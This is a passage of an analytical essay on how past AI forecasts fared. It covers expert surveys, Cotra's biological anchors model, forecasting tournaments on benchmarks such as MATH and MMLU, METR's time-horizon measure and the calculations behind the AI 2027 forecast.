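| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | mid-2021 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Do phone banking as well as a human operator | 2022 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade in high school | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
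| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2066 | 2059 | Not by June 2023 |

The essay forecast, which impressed Alexander most, was exactly right by the date he used but three years too late by the published one. If we keep his judgments but use the published dates, at least eight milestones came early and four or five came late, which makes the experts look somewhat conservative.

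The even split also has problems. Alexander's own table lists eight late milestones, not six, although one missed by only half a year. More importantly, he was counting in June 2023, when a milestone due in 2026 could only be early or undecided, and all six of his early milestones were due in 2026. Of the ten milestones already due, excluding a translation milestone due in 2023, two were on time and eight were late. The split looked even because forecasts that were too cautious for some 2026 milestones offset forecasts that were too optimistic for most of the earlier ones. Fifteen of the 32 milestones were dated exactly 2026, ten years after the survey, which suggests that many respondents used a round number for anything that sounded moderately hard.

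The score also depends on how strictly the milestones are judged. Alexander accepted the poker milestone because the program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but its chips were reset after every hand, unlike in a tournament, so a strict judge would call the milestone unmet that year. A lenient judge would add two milestones that Alexander rejected. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft players in matches announced in January 2019, though it never showed that it could beat the very best players half the time. DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test set in 2020, ahead of the published date of 2025 for mastering all Atari games.

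Later results matter more than these choices. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90. The survey's forecast for that was 2050. By 2026, AI systems were also proving theorems good enough for top journals, more than thirty years ahead of the forecast. Strictly, that milestone requires a machine to prove such theorems routinely and to come up with them itself, whereas people had usually picked the problems. Even so, Alexander's remark that the experts' errors were small no longer holds.

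The experts' largest errors were therefore conservative forecasts about abstract reasoning. They were too optimistic about several games and about handling clothes. Part of the reason may be that companies put their money into language models after 2016, while hardly anyone worked hard on Angry Birds. The survey's 2061 date for HLMI covers physical work as well as thinking, so these results don't show that the date is too late, let alone by how much. Alexander lost confidence in the experts when a repeat of the survey in 2022 did much worse.

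### Estimating AGI from the brain

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to base forecasts on a calculation instead of intuition. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it.

She was forecasting transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said she meant AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

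Cotra started with the brain, which has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Her central estimate was that this activity is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions) per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶, because artificial networks might be less efficient. She inferred from the usual ratio of computation to size in neural networks that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

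Training takes far more computation than running the finished model. Cotra's formula was:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ

*F* is the computation per second of experience and *P* is the number of parameters. *KP*ᵅ is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters because α is about 0.8. *H* is what Cotra called the horizon, the length of experience the model needs before an example gives it useful feedback. Predicting the next word gives feedback within about a second, but running a research project might not give any for months. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

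She therefore didn't choose one answer. She assigned weights to six hypotheses, or anchors, each with its own wide probability curve:

| Anchor | Computation that would be enough | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About a thousand times what one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
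| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation done by animals' nervous systems since they evolved | 10% |
| None | More than any of the above | 10% |

Cotra based the evolution anchor on the combined nervous systems of our ancestors and their populations, which she estimated at around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, or about 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years. She ruled out training requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already, or at least made a lot of money trying.

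The last step was to estimate how much computation the largest training run could use in each year. That depends on how much companies will spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how far better algorithms reduce the amount needed. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined curve that falls at or below the computation available that year. Suppose that in some year the computation a company can afford covers all of the lifetime and short-horizon curves, half of the genome and medium-horizon curves, and none of the others. The probability is then 5 + 20 + 5 + 15 = 45%.

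### A simplified calculation

For example, a model might use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and need 20 trillion training examples, with a horizon of nine hours (32,400 seconds) each. Training it would take 10¹⁶ × 32,400 × (2 × 10¹³), or about 6.5 × 10³³ FLOP, with 2020 algorithms.

Cotra's main settings put the cost of the largest training run in 2025 at $1 billion, which would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Algorithms would be four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The requirement was four million times larger.

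After 2025, spending doubles every two years, while hardware and algorithms each become twice as good every two and a half years. Together, these trends multiply effective computation by about 2.46 each year. Closing a four-million-fold gap takes ln(4,000,000) / ln(2.46), or about 17 years, so the model becomes affordable in 2042.

The forecast depends heavily on the horizon. With feedback after 30 seconds instead of nine hours, the forecast date is 2034. With feedback after a year, it is about 2054, partly because Cotra capped spending at 1% of GDP, which the largest run would reach in the early 2040s. After that, only better hardware, better algorithms and economic growth could make up the shortfall in compute.

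Cotra's full model gave a median of about 2052. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the debate, reports her other main results as a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Objections and replies

Many readers thought the anchors were arbitrary. Engineers don't work as evolution does, so it is unclear why the amount of computation in the history of animal life should indicate how much a company needs. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He expected a new approach to make the estimates irrelevant, and argued that if current methods would only pay off in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

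Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions Cotra hadn't made about how people would build transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard but still valued the method for putting bounds on when transformative AI would arrive.

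This is a reasonable defense of the method, since an upper bound is supposed to be late, but a weak defense of the 2052 median. Although Cotra said her long-horizon anchor erred on the conservative side, she also said the model's results were close to her overall views at the time, so people were right to read 2052 as a forecast.

Another problem is that the results depend heavily on the settings. Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version along with her best guess, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the three. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. The conservative median was 2090. Because the model allows such different results, it is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a forecast than for choosing among them.

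The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly amounted to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also pointed out that little work had gone into its forecast of algorithmic progress, which Cotra freely admitted. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for the rates of progress instead of ranges.

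In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reviewed these arguments six years after the original report. He found that progress had mostly come from computation, as Cotra assumed, and that no new approach as disruptive as the one Yudkowsky described had appeared. He thought the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the extreme ones cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

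*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that estimating the computation AGI requires was the hard part. It argues that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, improved on Cotra's model mainly by discarding the anchors and using his own estimate. The simplified calculation gives some support to both sides. Making the horizon a thousand times longer or shorter moves the date by eight to twelve years at Cotra's rates of progress, which is a large shift, but by about three years at the rates that actually occurred.

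### The inputs that were too slow

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. Part of the change came from correcting a mistake about prices. A dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, which moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier in the simplified calculation. She had also seen AI beat forecasts on several benchmarks and had found no sign that larger models had stopped improving.

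Her most important reason was that she had come to think AI that automates most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly produce AI that does the rest. Before that, she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. The new target was easier to reach and also made short horizons more plausible. Much of the twelve-year revision therefore came from changing the target, so not all of it is evidence that progress had been faster than she expected.

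Cotra also noticed pressures on her own judgment. A large change would make people doubt that she had been reasonable before, which gave her a motive to revise her timelines too slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and she rarely heard from anyone who thought hers were too short.

The revision mostly kept the least accurate input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Alexander, citing figures that the analyst John Crox took from Epoch AI, puts the actual rate at 200%, a tripling every year. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were fairly close, but she left out the trend toward longer training runs. Overall, she and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

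Cotra had some evidence for a faster rate. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed a slower halving time of about two and a half years, because researchers could not yet work on it directly as they can on a narrow, well-defined benchmark. Her argument was sensible, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. One reader of the 2022 update had already heard that newer data suggested a halving every year.

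In the simplified calculation, keeping the measured 16 months would have moved the date from 2042 to 2037. Using the actual tripling from 2020 onward moves it to 2031. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, the median similarly moved from 2043 to 2030.

That 2030 date shows how much the slow inputs mattered, but it isn't an independent forecast of AGI because it relies on the same guess about how much computation is enough, which measuring algorithmic progress can't test. It also doesn't show whether 2052 was too late for what Cotra set out to predict, an economy that doubles every two and a half years. AI could do most cognitive work well before the economy grew that fast, especially if construction, regulation or a shortage of robots slowed growth.

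## Forecasts made from 2019 to 2022 and how they came out

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, also paid for forecasts that could be checked much sooner than hers. In 2019 it commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, whose users competed for prize money. The forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the crowd's forecasts had erred in one direction.

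The questions covered four subjects: the best score on a benchmark by a certain date; computing power, such as how much computation a dollar would buy on the best graphics chips; the number of new papers in a branch of machine learning; and economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies.

For each of 69 questions, Prieto calculated the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the actual result fell. A result was at the 30th percentile if the crowd had given a 30% chance to results at or below it. When forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a statistical test detected no departure from an even spread across all the questions. But this was because errors in opposite directions offset each other, with benchmark scores mostly higher than the crowd expected and computing power and paper counts lower. Economic indicators were slightly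 lower than expected, by an amount that could easily be chance.

This fits a picture in which AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto has good reasons to doubt it. Several of the supercomputing questions were about a list of machines that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of those machines have no graphics chips. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT was released or soon afterward, so they provide little evidence about the period when the economic effects of language models might have started to show.

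The crowd wasn't very accurate on these questions. On Metaculus's log score, higher is better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The average score in the tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. With calibrated forecasts, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

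Other Metaculus forecasts from the period show no conservatism. Prieto found no bias in the forecasts on 34 resolved questions from a smaller series, which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered in late 2019 and early 2020. He also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the site, which found weak signs that users had expected too much progress. Until about 2021, the only evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress comes from benchmarks.

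### Competition mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked forecasters to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. His research group had helped create two of them, MATH and MMLU. MATH contains problems from high school mathematics contests, on which a small sample of computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from exams in dozens of subjects, up to professional level. The third benchmark tested whether AI could recognize actions in short videos, and the fourth tested whether it could classify images altered to fool it.

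| Benchmark | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result | Within the forecasters' 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters thought a score above 20% within a year was extremely unlikely. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tested robustness to altered images. Steinhardt found these results worrying because they meant capabilities were growing faster than expected, while robustness, which matters for safety, was growing more slowly than expected.

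Google published the 50.3% score on MATH, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. Before that the record was still about 7%, so if the deadline had been June 29, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The longer forecasts were too low by a margin that timing can't explain. The same forecasters expected 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, so AI had passed their 2025 forecast at least two years early.

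Small prizes may have given the forecasters little reason to try hard, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, but people who avoided these problems did little better. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per question for each participant. Eli Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*, published his own forecasts and thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the software limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software with no such limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than the score Minerva reached in 2022.

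It is less clear how AI researchers would have done. Sarma and colleagues say the contest showed that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, but no group of experts had put forecasts on record in 2021. Steinhardt did write at the time that the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were higher than he would have guessed. He thought most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did, and one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because AI was nowhere near solving it. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he says his impression of experts came from informal hallway conversations.

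In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were good. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should give about 74%.

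His published reasoning shows why his MATH forecast worked. He listed the improvements he could foresee and could easily imagine them adding 14 percentage points. The actual gain was about 19, but his median was still slightly too high because he had also left room for improvements he couldn't name. He thinks the improvements he listed mostly had the effects he expected, except that he forgot models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. Two questions are far too few to prove skill, but they show that someone who had just been badly surprised could correct for it within a year.

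One participant in the contest commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, many months before OpenAI announced it. Forecasters without such access were therefore guessing at both future AI progress and what companies could already do but hadn't yet published.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison of generalists and specialists, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Williams and the institute report. The introduction to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers, and other accounts repeat the mistake or say only that the groups were about equal in size.

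Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions and forecast again. There were prizes for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the number of questions as 59, while the institute counts 172, apparently because most questions covered several dates. Most of the questions concerned nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and many won't be settled for decades. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views on the long-run threats.

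By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The Olympiad question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems first performed at that level in July 2025.

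| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too conservative on all four questions, the superforecasters more so. For a rough comparison, we can read each figure as the chance of a result at least that good and multiply the four figures in each column, which gives about 0.002 for the experts and 0.00003 for the superforecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster making four unrelated forecasts would get a product as small as the experts' about 13% of the time, and one as small as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time. The four questions were related, however, which makes a run of misses more likely for both groups. The experts' record is therefore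 consistent with fairly ordinary bad luck, but luck is a much less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' record.

Some of the gap may come from how closely forecasters followed the news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only slightly above what Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt attributes this to the superforecasters overlooking Minerva, which the experts had apparently taken into account. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but the final ones were still too low, even though one participant had cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

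Metaculus users made a similar partial correction. After Minerva, they moved their date for an Olympiad gold medal from about ten years away to about seven. AI systems reached that level in three years.

At least one 2022 forecast on these benchmarks was too high. In elifland's *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), Metaculus users forecast the top score on the hardest QuALITY questions, under a scoring rule modeled on the SAT. The crowd's forecast for the start of 2025 was 80.6, and the result was 69.7. Only 36 people took part and the scoring was different, so this doesn't contradict the XPT result, but it shows that the choice of test and scoring rule can reverse the direction of the error.

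Tournament participants also forecast whether AGI would exist by given years, defined by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say it existed. The superforecasters' median was a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. The AI experts' median was 9% by 2030 and 46% by 2050, but Forecasting Research Institute figures show that only five of them answered, so a single different answer could have moved their median a long way.

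### Whether the lag was special to AI

The XPT participants made the opposite error about climate technology by expecting too much progress, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

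In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have scored better because they understood their field, or only because specialists tend to be hopeful about whatever they work on and AI happened to advance quickly. Their attention to Minerva is some evidence for the first explanation. But two climate measures and four closely related AI measures are too little evidence to decide between them.

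People may underestimate software and overestimate anything that someone has to build or sell, though spending on AI is a serious exception. One good model is enough to set a benchmark record, while a hydrogen plant needs permits, equipment and buyers. The Metaculus tournament had the same split between benchmarks and everything else. But forecasts of AI spending were far too low, even though it depends on investors, chips and data centers.

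Planned Obsolescence reports that both XPT groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. By that figure, spending had reached the bottom of the forecast range about seven years early, though he may have been counting more than the final training run. The forecasts were so far off because participants expected spending to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters' answers implied annual growth of 6% to 11% and the experts' implied 6% to 20%, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%.

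The experts started with much higher forecasts of spending, but discussions with the superforecasters led them to lower their numbers, which made their forecasts less accurate. The superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

Overall, the superforecasters were still nearly identical in accuracy to experts answering questions in their own fields, across all 38 questions. Both groups did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. The typical participant, however, did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare disasters that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no sign that it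 beat extending the trend.

Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on questions where expecting little change works well. The same habit leads to large errors when a score can go from 7% to 50% in one day. Forecasters needed wider distributions, with more probability on large gains. Extrapolating more would not have been enough, because a simple trend line would also have missed that jump.

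### A thirteen-year shift in one year

AI researchers themselves were answering questions about AGI during the same months. In mid-2022, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey, and 738 people responded. It ran the survey again in late 2023 with authors from six leading conferences and journals instead of two, and received 2,778 responses. These are the median dates from all three surveys:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
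|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Researchers who were learning from evidence should change their answers this way after a surprising year, but if they were giving rough impressions that vary with the mood of the field, the new dates deserve no more trust than the old ones.

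Experts had new evidence to learn from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. According to Planned Obsolescence, within months of the 2022 survey these models could write a high school history essay and answer simple factual questions better than an expert, both of which respondents had expected to take years. Forecasts for the two AGI questions also shortened by almost the same proportion, although different respondents answered them. The HLMI forecast fell from 38 years to 24, a cut of 37%, and the full automation forecast fell from 142 years to 93, a cut of 35%. The other groups of experts that 80,000 Hours reviewed also shortened their forecasts in these years.

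Sampling error is too small to explain the 13-year change in the HLMI forecast. If 400 people each give a probability, the standard error of the average is at most 2.5 percentage points (0.5 / √400). In the 2016 survey, the averaged HLMI curve rose from 10% to 50% over 36 years, or about 1.1 points a year, so an error of 2.5 points would shift the forecast by a little over two years. The wider range of conferences and journals in the 2023 survey might account for some of the remaining change.

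Question wording is unlikely to explain the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though it is the more obvious explanation. In 2016, asking for years rather than probabilities changed the forecast by about 13 years, as much as the later shift. But the 2022 and 2023 surveys both used both versions of the question. If the wording distorted both surveys equally, the dates are unreliable but the change between them can still be real, just as a badly adjusted scale can still show that someone has lost weight.

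Full automation is different because its date had already moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022. Waiting alone would add six of those years if the chance of the milestone were the same every year. It is hard to think of any news from that period that would justify the other 20, since GPT-3 and AI that could write code had both arrived well ahead of most expectations. The shift was large partly because the 2016 curve for full automation rose so slowly. It took 102 years to climb from 10% to 50%, or about 0.4 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point change in the average probability moves the date about 13 years, compared with less than five for HLMI. Headlines about a 48-year shift therefore exaggerate how much anyone had changed their mind.

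Neither survey can show whether any individual researcher changed their mind, since AI Impacts drew a new sample each time. Still, the change in the HLMI forecast is too large to be sampling error, came right after relevant news and went in the direction of that news, so most of it probably came from researchers learning from that news.

Researchers could have learned much of this earlier. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was only modestly better than ones OpenAI had offered to programmers earlier in 2022, and Minerva's score on MATH was public while the 2022 survey was still open. GPT-4 was a real advance, but ChatGPT mainly made existing abilities obvious to people who hadn't been following them, including many who published at the field's best conferences. If everyone surveyed in 2022 had tried the best models available in the middle of that year, the survey might have given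 a date well before 2060.

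## How the short timelines of 2025 were built

Benchmarks such as MATH are hard to extrapolate far ahead because AI approaches the top score within a few years, which ends the trend. In March 2025, METR published a measure with no top score, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) rated each AI by the length of the tasks it could complete, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. The AI Futures Project then used the trend in time horizons to forecast that AI could take over the work of AI companies' programmers before 2030.

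### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, nearly all in software. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven were eight-hour machine learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

To time the tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts don't distort much. Researchers estimated the times for the 21 tasks that had no human timings.

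Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. An AI with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, which is about typical, should succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

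The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which is almost 12 doublings in a little over six years. A line fitted through all the leading models gives one doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The pace since 2024 looks faster, but estimates vary a lot. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set to 228 tasks, gives 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the old tasks, those figures were 165 and 109 days. METR added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15, which made progress look about a quarter faster.

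### From five hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to tasks that take a month (167 hours) of work. They chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as a new employee does.

On the newer tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes, or about 5.3 hours. A month is 31 times as long, and log₂ 31 is about 5, so the horizon has to double five times. An AI's horizon for 80% success is typically about a fifth as long as its horizon for 50%, which adds another 2.3 doublings. The dates then depend on how long each doubling takes:

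| Doubling time | 50% success on month-long tasks | 80% success on month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | October 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4 months | July 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 3 months | February 2027 | September 2027 |

Uncertainty about the starting point affects the forecast date less than uncertainty about the doubling time. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, but at four months per doubling, that range moves the date by less than five months in either direction. Switching from a four-month doubling time to a seven-month one moves it by 15 months.

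The tasks are almost all software tasks, so these are not AGI dates. To forecast something like AGI from the trend, a forecaster also has to decide what horizon would be long enough, whether the pace will change, and how much harder real work is than METR's tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends a straight line on a graph as a good starting point for a forecast, and most of the group's modeling concerns what to add to that line.

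### The forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published the calculations behind *AI 2027* in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but 30 times as fast. It must also use so little computing power that the company can run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its total. This milestone is narrower than AGI, and they chose it because they expected AI research to speed up sharply once a company reached it.

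The forecasters used two methods, one of which extended METR's trend. It started from the 15-minute horizon at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time and assumed that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years.

Both gave a 40 to 45% chance that growth would be superexponential, meaning that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Their reasoning was that going from one-month to two-month tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, at least for people. These are the dates that the horizon trend alone gives, counting from March 2025:

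| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they sell. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. At Lifland's middle settings, the full model gave September 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant and January 2027 if it kept shrinking. These dates differ from those in the table mostly because of the assumed speedup.

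### Counting the gaps between a benchmark and a job

Lifland put more weight on the other method, which started from RE-Bench. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best people on it in 2026. But RE-Bench problems are much tidier than real research engineering. They involve little code, and the AI can check its score whenever it likes. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed what an AI with a top score would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates:

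| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

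FutureSearch expected the longest tasks to be slightly less of an obstacle than Lifland did, but it expected nearly everything else to be harder. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains FutureSearch's later dates. It points out that even speeding up one piece of code involves choosing an approach, dividing the work among a team of agents and combining the results.

The months in the table are at the 2024 pace, but the forecasters expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make research on algorithms 8.5 times as fast. He attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so overall progress would then be (1 + 8.5) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast as in 2024. The speedup would start small and grow. If AI made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast at the start, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress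 would take about 28 months.

The published code got this step wrong. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, it could apply a speedup of 3.06 where the forecasters had intended 1.87. In the simplified calculation, this bug shortens the 28 months to 22. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had made their model's median about nine months too early.

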